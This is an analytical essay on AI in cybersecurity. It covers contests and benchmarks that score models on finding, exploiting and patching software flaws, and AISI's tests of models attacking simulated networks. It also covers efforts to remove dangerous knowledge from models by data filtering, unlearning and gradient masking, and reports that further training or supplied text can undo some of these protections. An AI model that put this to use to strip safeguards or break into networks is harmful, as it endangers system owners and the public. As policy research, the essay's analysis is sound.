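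Even a successful proof occasionally helps an attacker. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption method with a proof that anyone who could read messages without the key could also factor a very large number, which was thought to be infeasible. Buterin recounts, drawing on a later critique by Koblitz and Menezes, that Ron Rivest soon saw the drawback. If attackers could trick the key's owner into decrypting messages of their choice, they could follow the steps of the proof to factor the number and break the encryption. This problem is peculiar to certain proofs in cryptography, and a proof that a function never reads past the end of a message gives attackers no such method.

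### Does this work need frontier models?

Writing proofs seems to require frontier models less than large code translations do. Buterin found both Claude and DeepSeek 4 Pro capable of it. He rates Leanstral slightly below DeepSeek, but it runs on his laptop, though slowly, and beats much larger general models on the benchmarks he cites. Leanstral uses only 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, developers could train such a model on about 28 trillion tokens before reaching the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Buterin's ratings are one user's impressions, though, and verifying a large C++ program may require more understanding of the program than of Lean.

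There is less reason for confidence about translation. Sumner calls his project the bleeding edge of what was possible, and he doesn't report trying it with an older model. A pause that began in 2025 might have prevented the project, or only made it slower and more expensive. If safer code requires a stronger and more dangerous model, slowing dangerous technology also slows protective technology, and the advice to favour the protective kind becomes hard to follow.

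A pause that began after such models existed would be less of a problem, because defenders could use them to rewrite and verify old software during the pause and keep the results afterwards. Each new model restarts the race to find individual flaws, but even a better model can't find a violation of condition A in code that provably satisfies it, provided that the checker and the proof's assumptions are sound. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect AI to help attackers more in the short term but think that measures including software designed to be secure from the start could eventually reverse this. A consultation by the American National Academies, described in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, similarly treats restricted access to the best models as a way to gain time, and expects long-term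 security to depend more on resilient systems.

If governments wanted better models for this work during a pause, they would have to let somebody train a model that could probably attack as well. They could keep it in a guarded facility and release only the proofs and the rewritten programs. Recipients of a proof wouldn't have to trust the model, the facility or the government, because they could run the checker themselves. They would need to be more careful with a rewritten program. Rust's compiler can confirm that code follows the language's memory rules, but it wouldn't catch a hidden password that lets an intelligence service log in, because that breaks none of those rules. Recipients would want either a proof that the new program behaves the same as the old one or a great deal of testing.

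None of this would stop someone from logging in with a stolen password, though safer code would still protect many people. But somebody has to pay for that code. Bun had an enormous test suite and belonged to the company that made the model, while the volunteers who maintain old C libraries often have neither advantage.

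## Finding, exploiting and fixing flaws: how closely the skills move together

The claim that attack and defence are entangled in cybersecurity can mean any of three things. The first is that the skills rise together, so each generation of models is better at both than the last. The second is that training a model for one skill produces the other. The third is that attackers and defenders benefit equally, which depends on how they use the models as well as on what the models can do. A carve-out for defensive AI could work even if the skills have risen together so far, because developers might still find a way to train only the skill they want. A carve-out would make little sense if teaching a model to repair software always taught it to attack.

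Cybersecurity is a good field for testing these claims because a computer can check whether an attack works and whether a patch stops it. But few studies measure both skills, and fewer track both from one model to the next.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA has run two contests for systems that deal with software flaws without human help. Systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016) detected, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report by the team that won the second contest. That contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), used real open-source software and concentrated on finding and repairing flaws.

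In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the August 2025 final with help from the organisers and all seven finalists. Each team's system ran for about 143 hours, with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in programs written in C and Java, most of them modelled on past flaws.

A team earned one or two points for an input that made a program crash or otherwise misbehave, and three to six for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working. Teams that submitted at the last minute got half the points. A team could also gain up to seven points by correctly linking its findings about the same flaw, or lose up to seven by linking them wrongly.

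In the 2024 semifinal, a team's patch counted only if the team had also triggered the flaw. The organisers dropped this rule for the final because it penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. Instead, they tested each patch against every team's triggering inputs, so a team could score for repairing a flaw it had been unable to trigger. Nobody had to write a full exploit. Making a program crash confirms that a flaw is real, but a thief would still have to turn the crash into a way to steal something.

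Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 known flaws, which puts the success rates at 77 per cent for finding and 61 per cent for patching. With Zhang and colleagues' count of 63, the rates would be 86 and 68 per cent. The teams also found 18 unplanted flaws and patched 11 of them.

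DARPA (2024) reported that 22 planted flaws were found at the semifinal and 15 of them, or 68 per cent, were patched. A year later the share had risen to 80 per cent, but the programs and rules had also changed, so this is only weak evidence that repair was catching up with discovery.

The organisers put the average cost of a successful task at about $152, which ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* compares with bug bounties of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a "task" could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a set of linked findings. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,650 for each of the 54 flaws they patched (43 planted and 11 real). A single system would presumably have cost less per flaw, because the seven teams often duplicated each other's work.

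Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the scores makes it possible to compare discovery with repair, team by team:

| Team | Points for triggering inputs | Points for patches | Patch points ÷ input points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 2.1 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.9 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 1.9 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 1.3 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 1.1 |
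| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 0.2 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

The correlation between the two sets of points is about 0.62, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rises to 0.92 without 42-b3yond-6ug, which lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted patches. This is weaker evidence that the skills go together than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and stopped early, so it scored badly on everything. The teams could also draw on the same approved commercial models, so differences in their scores reflect engineering more than models.

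The last column shows more about individual teams. A patch was worth three times as many points as a triggering input, and a late submission lost at most half its points. A team that patched every flaw it triggered would therefore have earned at least 1.5 times as many points for patches as for inputs. Fuzzing Brain, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug fell below that ratio, so each must have triggered some flaws that it never got a good patch accepted for.

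In the contest, systems could sometimes repair a flaw without first triggering it. Three teams tried to patch some flaws they had not managed to trigger, and DARPA counts three such patches among the 11 for real flaws. For the rest of their patches, the systems reran an input that had triggered the flaw to check whether the program still misbehaved. Going by this small sample, a defensive system that could not confirm flaws would lose much of its usefulness, but not all of it.

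### Scoring the same agents on exploitation and repair

*BountyBench* (2025), by Andy Zhang, Joey Ji and colleagues, tested exploitation directly. The researchers took 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. They gave AI agents three separate jobs: find a flaw, exploit one that the researchers had described, and patch one. The agents included two commercial programming tools, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the researchers' own agents running various models.

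| Agent | Flaws exploited | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agents | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |

These scores rise together only loosely. The three programming tools were within one flaw of each other at patching, but the best of them exploited ten more flaws than the worst. All three were much better at patching than at exploiting. Their makers had built them to edit code, which probably helped more with patching. Easier patching tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the custom agents did about equally well at both.

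Finding flaws was far harder than exploiting or patching them. The best agent, Codex CLI with o3-high, found 12.5 per cent of them. An agent of 2025 could therefore be excellent at patching for a maintainer who already had a bug report, but of little use to an attacker who needed a new flaw. The scores are old now, and the 90 per cent score for patching left later models little room to show improvement, unlike the scores for finding and exploiting.

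*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) compares how often an older and a newer model could exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws, and Mozilla had fixed them before the test. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These exploits worked on the engine alone, without the sandbox that would help contain an attack in the full browser.

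Mozilla's fixes to Firefox also rose more than tenfold, to 271, with the same change of model. So exploiting flaws and finding them for repair both improved sharply, on one program, from one model to its successor. This is the best evidence here that the skills rise together.

These counts don't show that the skills rose by the same amount. The number of vulnerabilities depends on how much code people searched and for how long, while the number of exploits comes from repeated attempts on flaws the models already had. Mozilla's count also reflects the model's skill at finding flaws more than its skill at patching them, and finding flaws is the part of defence that attackers also do.

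### What the attack tests of 2026 leave out

After Mythos Preview appeared, evaluators published a great deal about how well models attack. In AISI's tests in April 2026, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on self-contained, expert-level hacking puzzles, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and was the first model to finish the attack.

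AISI also estimates the longest cyber task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months the previous November. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

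GPT-6 Astra later broke into a hardened network that AISI calls "Zero Energy". Unlike The Last Ones, this network had no route for the attacker built into it. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its defences. These included encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. The models had to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems, and they received no guidance beyond that goal.

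Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they finished, so success rates alone would not show that the newer one was much faster and cheaper.

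AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, because the test was run with safeguards off. The test had other limits. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest patches.

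The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. An attack lasting 15 hours would give defenders time to act, so Peter Haigh of the NCSC had good reason to be cautious about whether the models could evade a security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

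Irregular, another evaluator, found a similar jump with different tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for every model. Even so, the improvement on all three levels makes it unlikely that the Zero Energy result came only from a badly configured router.

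None of these results has a counterpart in defence. AISI could have given GPT-6 Astra a week to secure Zero Energy and then measured how much longer the next attacker took, or assigned one copy of the model to spot the intruder. Without such tests, the published scores can show that attack skill has risen steeply, but not whether defensive skill has risen as fast, faster or hardly at all.

### Does training one skill produce the other?

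Anthropic says it did not specifically train Mythos Preview to write exploits. It attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and says the same improvements made the model better at patching. If this is right, developers can build a model capable of dangerous attacks without meaning to. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, because only Anthropic knows what the model was trained on. Even without specific training on exploits, a large collection of code and text will contain plenty about security.

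Anthropic's explanation supports the idea that one cause lies behind both skills. That differs from one skill producing the other, and a small model shows why the difference matters. Let *G* stand for a model's general ability, *A* for skill that is useful only in attack and *D* for skill that is useful only in defence:

attack score = G + A

defence score = G + D

Suppose that the three quantities vary independently across AI models, and that *A* and *D* have the same variance. The correlation between the scores is then the variance of *G* divided by the sum of the variances of *G* and *A*. If *G* has a variance of 4 and the others have a variance of 1, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A researcher who tested fifty such models would find that good defenders were usually good attackers too. But a developer who managed to raise *D* alone would still improve a model's defense without making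 it any better at attacking.

A frontier pause with a carve-out relies on progress in *D*. It is meant to hold *G* at today's level while people keep improving whatever is specific to defence. Anthropic's account is discouraging, because defenders' largest recent gains apparently came through *G*. BountyBench is somewhat encouraging, since agents that were equally good at patching differed widely in their ability to exploit. Much of what Codex CLI and Claude Code added to their underlying models was ordinary software for handling code, which people could still improve during a pause.

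An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would take one model and train a copy of it on nothing but software repairs. They would train a second copy on the same amount of programming that had nothing to do with security, and test both on repair and exploitation. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

| | Repair score | Exploit score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 20 |
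| After general programming | 48 | 25 |
| After repair training | 60 | 26 |

Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that 20 points of repair had brought six points of exploitation with them. But five of those six came with the general programming too. Repair training added 12 points of repair beyond what the other copy gained, and only one of exploitation:

extra exploit skill per point of extra repair skill = (26 − 25)/(60 − 48) ≈ 0.08

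A result near zero would favour a carve-out for models that repair software, while a result near one would count against it. The AI Cyber Challenge, BountyBench and the Firefox comparison can't provide this number because they tested finished systems. Some developers are approaching the same question from the opposite direction, by trying to reduce attack skill during training.

The answer could also differ between defensive jobs. Training a model to find flaws for maintainers also teaches it to find them for attackers, so the number would presumably be close to one. Writing a patch for a flaw that somebody has already described relies less on the skills an attacker needs. A developer might have to give up training a model to find flaws and only train it to patch them, and the resulting tool would rely on people or other systems to tell it what to repair.

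### Do both sides benefit equally?

Even equal skill at attack and defense could help one side more in practice. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, looked for this by having AI agents attack and defend at the same time. They held 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking practice. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

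Defence had a statistically significant advantage over attack only when any patch counted as a success. Out of 46 team results, the defending agent patched at least one flaw in 25 (54.3 per cent), while the attacking agent got into the opponent's machine in 13 (28.3 per cent). But a patch that knocks out the service it protects is a poor defence. The defenders' successes fell to 11 when teams also had to keep their services running throughout, and to seven when they also had to keep out every intruder. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 13.

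Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers. But with so few matches, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. If the 46 results were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the attackers' 28.3 per cent and the defenders' 23.9 per cent would run from about 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. Defenders also started with full control of their own machine, while attackers had only the other machine's address. This is realistic, but it means the scores reflect the unequal starting positions as much as any difference in skill.

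Most matches also ended without much of an attack. Twelve of the 23 were draws, usually because neither side captured anything and both kept their services up, and only three teams won by capturing data. Given 15 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra might compromise a machine that withstood Claude Sonnet 4 for 15 minutes. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested, and they conclude by urging defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind.

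Outside such contests, people first have to decide what "equally" means. Lohn points out that researchers have measured the balance between attack and defence by money spent, damage done, how readily states attack each other, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. These measures can give conflicting results. Even the simplest, money spent, is hard to apply, because estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by up to six orders of magnitude. Lohn prefers to ask what would shift the balance in the defenders' favour.

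Guo and colleagues compared how far attackers and defenders had adopted AI. They sorted the evidence for each stage of attack and defence into four levels, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. Defenders were using AI to detect threats but had barely begun using it to decide which flaws mattered and to repair them. Overall, AI had influenced defence less than attack. Most AI attacks on software were still confined to research, but criminals were already using AI to deceive people on a large scale. Adoption has since moved quickly on both sides. ARTEX has brought automated attacks on software into ordinary crime, and Project Glasswing has used AI to find flaws for maintainers.

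The Zero Energy result illustrates how the same skill can help attackers more than defenders. A company with a network like that one and access to GPT-6.2 Astra could have the model break in and report how it did so for about $168, and an attacker with the same access would pay the same. But the company would then have to change its network without interrupting anybody's work, and Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. He expects models with comparable skills to become openly available during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier.

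## Attempts to remove the dangerous part of a model in training

Once a company publishes an open-weight model, it can't recall the copies, and anyone with one can train it to stop refusing requests. Some researchers have therefore tried to build general models that lack a dangerous ability but are good at everything else. If this worked for hacking, a company could publish a model that repaired software but couldn't attack it, and governments could exempt such models from a pause. Most experiments so far have removed biological or medical knowledge from small models.

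### Leaving documents out

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers can filter that collection first. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They measured success with the biology questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice benchmark from 2024. Its questions are fairly harmless in themselves, but a model that can answer them probably knows more dangerous things too. The filter worked in three steps:

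1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the subject and listed their key terms, about 6,000 in all according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post.
2. A simple program searched the training data for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about nine in ten.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones to discard.

The researchers skipped the third step for most of the data and discarded everything the word list caught, which was 8.4 per cent of documents. In a smaller collection used at the end of training, the word list alone removed 9.4 per cent of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5 per cent. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

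The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the WMDP questions, they scored no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better when they saw all four answers, but a model can easily score well in that format without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original benchmark, so the researchers discarded many questions that models could answer by guesswork.

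Anthropic got a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The score of a medium-sized model on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25:

share of above-chance score removed = (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

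The model therefore kept two-thirds of its small advantage over guessing. Its scores on code, prose and general knowledge didn't fall significantly, but stricter filters hurt its performance in chemistry and biology. Deciding what counted as harmful was also difficult. The classifier that did best on artificial examples made the filter slightly worse when the team added it as a second check on real documents.

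If a harmless document contains a few dangerous sentences, a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in other subjects. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as this model with one seven-thousandth of the training computation. To match a model trained with whole documents filtered out, it needed about one-thirtieth.

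### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires developers to train a model from scratch. Unlearning would be much cheaper because it alters a finished model. *The WMDP Benchmark* also proposed an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains the model further on text about the forbidden subject, pushing its internal activity towards a random pattern so that it can't process the text properly. It also trains the model on other text, to keep its activity there close to what it was before.

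RMU lowered models' scores, but later tests found that it mostly hid the knowledge. Fairly little further training has sometimes restored what unlearning methods had apparently removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared how much biology text a model needed to regain its knowledge of the subject. It needed 13 million tokens after RMU and 92 million after strict filtering. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so restoring the filtered model was closer to teaching it the subject from scratch.

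O'Brien and colleagues tested a newer method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The protection quickly failed when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a hospital that adapted such a model to its own records might remove it by accident. The models trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same training, and they also resisted 300 million tokens of training on the subject that had been filtered out.

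That is still a small amount of training, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to do it could cheaply do more. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good data than to do the training, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their questions and documents. O'Brien's team also added false information about biological threats to the training data, which often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing the right answers.

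### Confining knowledge and deleting it

Shilov and colleagues tried a third method, selective gradient masking, which lets a model learn the dangerous subject but confines the knowledge to a part that developers can delete. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and 64 of 4,096 other processing units. They treated three kinds of text differently:

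| Text | Reserved part during reading | What the model updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | The reserved part only |
| Labelled as another subject | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | The whole network |

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. At any given level of general knowledge, the model then knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Restoring its knowledge of biology took as much text as it did for a model trained on strictly filtered data. The method made training about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

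The method's main advantage is that it tolerates mistakes in the labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish children's stories and tried to remove its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text. The reserved part had learned Spanish from the labelled stories, so training on the unlabelled ones mostly changed that part too. If they had only filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

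Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 possible versions of the model. Training it took a fifth of the resources needed to train the five filtered models they compared it with. Removal became more effective as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but they ran only one test at each of the two largest sizes, and frontier models are much larger.

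### Rare facts and common skills

The main argument about all three methods is that they work much better for abilities that depend on rare facts than for abilities built from common skills. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need results that appear in only a few papers, and a model that never saw those papers can't easily work them out. Finding a missing length check, however, requires understanding how programs use memory, what a message contains and what the programmer intended. Millions of harmless documents teach these things, including the ones that teach programmers to write the check.

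A rough calculation shows how much more data a developer would lose by filtering out a common skill:

share of data removed = share that teaches the ability × share of it caught ÷ share of flagged text that really teaches it

Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier could catch 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. If 0.1 per cent of a collection taught a dangerous subject, a filter this accurate would remove 0.22 per cent of the data, a loss the developer would hardly notice. If 20 per cent of the collection taught programming, the same filter would remove 45 per cent. Even a perfect filter would remove the 20 per cent from which the model learns to program.

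The experiments partly support this argument. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories but left out every story about a deadline or time limit. The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that was 65 per cent of the way through training. Stories about deadlines use much the same words and plots as other stories, so leaving them out made little difference. Leaving out medicine had a far greater effect in Rathi and Radford's experiment, although their model was also much larger and they measured the effect differently.

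O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and behaviour. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. A model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive, and examples of abuse may help it learn what to avoid.

But medicine is a large subject rather than a rare fact, and Rathi and Radford's model lost both individual medical facts and most of its ability to answer medical questions. They could remove this knowledge because a classifier can usually recognise medical text. This suggests that the rarity of the knowledge matters less than whether developers can tell which text teaches it. Identifying that text can be difficult. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

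Some cybersecurity knowledge is distinct from general computing knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes an unlearning method that greatly lowered a model's scores on WMDP's questions about offensive cybersecurity, with little effect on its answers to general computing questions. This is the best evidence here that the two can be separated. However, a model that fails questions about hacking could still notice an exploitable flaw in a program, such as a missing length check.

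Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module on security research papers, while the rest of the model learned from ordinary code. They could remove much of what the papers taught, but they measured this by how well the model predicted text and didn't test whether it could find or exploit flaws. They warn that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and defensive security as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can work.

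Knowledge needed for parts of some attacks may still be easier to remove. An attack on a power station might depend on how one manufacturer's equipment responds to unusual commands, which few documents explain. A model trained without those documents would be less useful for that attack, though it could still help an intruder get into the power company's office network.

### Supplying the missing facts

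A filtered model can also learn a missing fact from its user. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the information, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

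O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may not help them much. This is persuasive for a single fact, but less so if a model with a search tool can read hundreds of papers and combine what they contain, which a beginner couldn't do. O'Brien has since argued that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, and that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve.

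Attackers can supply missing information especially easily in cybersecurity. To look for a flaw, they give the model the program's code, which already contains the flaw. If the model doesn't know why an unchecked length is dangerous, they can add MITRE's public description of the mistake. A model that programs well enough to repair the code can presumably follow that description.

Defenders can use this method too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive facts in a database and let its model consult them only when helping trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then use the same model as the public and still get the virology it needs.

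### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to reduce the hacking ability of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, a week after announcing Project Glasswing. The company said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, ITPro reported. It also added safeguards to block dangerous requests.

Opus 4.7's ordinary work doesn't seem to have suffered much. Quartz (2026) reported that it was better at software engineering than Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported that its score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1 to 80.6 per cent. Its cyber abilities stayed about the same, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which summarises the model's system card (the developer's published report on its abilities and risks). If coding and hacking skills were completely inseparable, both should have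 improved.

This is weak evidence that Anthropic's attempt worked, though it is encouraging for anyone who hopes to separate defensive from offensive AI. Hacking ability might have stayed level anyway, for instance because most of the new training concerned other kinds of work. To find out, one would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the attempt. The improvement also resumed with the next model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when run without its safeguards, though still far behind Mythos Preview.

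The harm to defenders is just as uncertain. Companies used Opus 4.7 through Claude Security to patch many flaws, so it was clearly still useful for repairs, but they might have patched more with a model that Anthropic had not tried to weaken. Anthropic left the dangerous ability in Fable 5 and relied on classifiers instead.

### What defenders lose

Removing a subject from a model takes it away from everyone who uses the model. A model with little knowledge of virology is a poor assistant to a vaccine researcher, and if developers did manage to remove the ability to find software flaws, maintainers would lose it as well as attackers. The model may also answer questions it no longer has the knowledge to answer. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered a medical question by stating that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A security team would be better off with a model that refused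 to review a patch than with one that approved it without the knowledge to judge it.

Developers can train a filtered model to refuse questions about the subject removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model, while refusing few other questions. But filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make one answer questions about strokes while refusing questions about epidemics.

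Rathi and Radford, Shilov and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues therefore suggest offering two or more versions of a model and letting only trusted users use those with the dangerous knowledge. This is another form of differential access, and it still depends on vetting. It would protect the public version better than classifiers do, because someone who got past the safeguards would find much less dangerous knowledge in the model. Thieves could still steal the complete version from the company.

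A frontier pause would make the better methods, filtering and selective masking, harder to use because both require training a model from scratch. Even O'Brien and colleagues' small models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations each by the usual formula. Under the MIRI draft, a training run of that size would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Training a filtered version of a current frontier model would exceed the draft's upper limit, even if the result were no more capable than the original. Without an exemption, developers would be left with unlearning, the easiest of the three methods to undo.

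## Whether specialised models keep up with general ones on defensive work

If developers can't reliably remove the attack skill from a general model, governments could exempt from a pause only defensive models that were never general. That exemption would do little good unless those models could stop attackers who use general ones. Companies that sell security models often claim that their models outperform general ones, and they may be right for some tasks. But "specialised" can mean three different things, and a pause would affect each differently.

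### Three meanings of "specialised"

A specialised model can be a small one that its developers trained for a single domain. AlphaFold is an example, and so is Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Cisco took a small general model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it on 8 billion more tokens of text about cybersecurity. By the usual formula, this took

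6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations

The MIRI draft would let anyone do about 26 times as much training without permission. The same allowance would cover small models built for attack. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters on cheap hardware.

Companies also tune their frontier models for one domain, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Google's Sec-Gemini combines a Gemini model with current threat information. Under the MIRI draft, a company could keep tuning a model it already had, within limits, but couldn't apply the same tuning to a more capable one.

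Other specialised tools are ordinary software built around a general model that hasn't been retrained. The software chooses which code to show the model, asks it questions in a fixed order and checks its answers. Most of the engineering in the AI Cyber Challenge went into software of this kind. A pause wouldn't stop engineers from improving it.

Small specialised models depend on larger general ones for training data. For a later version of Foundation-Sec, Cisco used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate about two million training examples. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look for flaws in code, using the reasoning of two larger general models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, after discarding wrong answers. During a pause, developers could keep using existing general models to train small ones, but they wouldn't get better general models, so small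 models would probably improve more slowly than they have recently.

A pause would make it easier for narrow tools to keep up if it also held back attackers' general models, but not if some developers ignored it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

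### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

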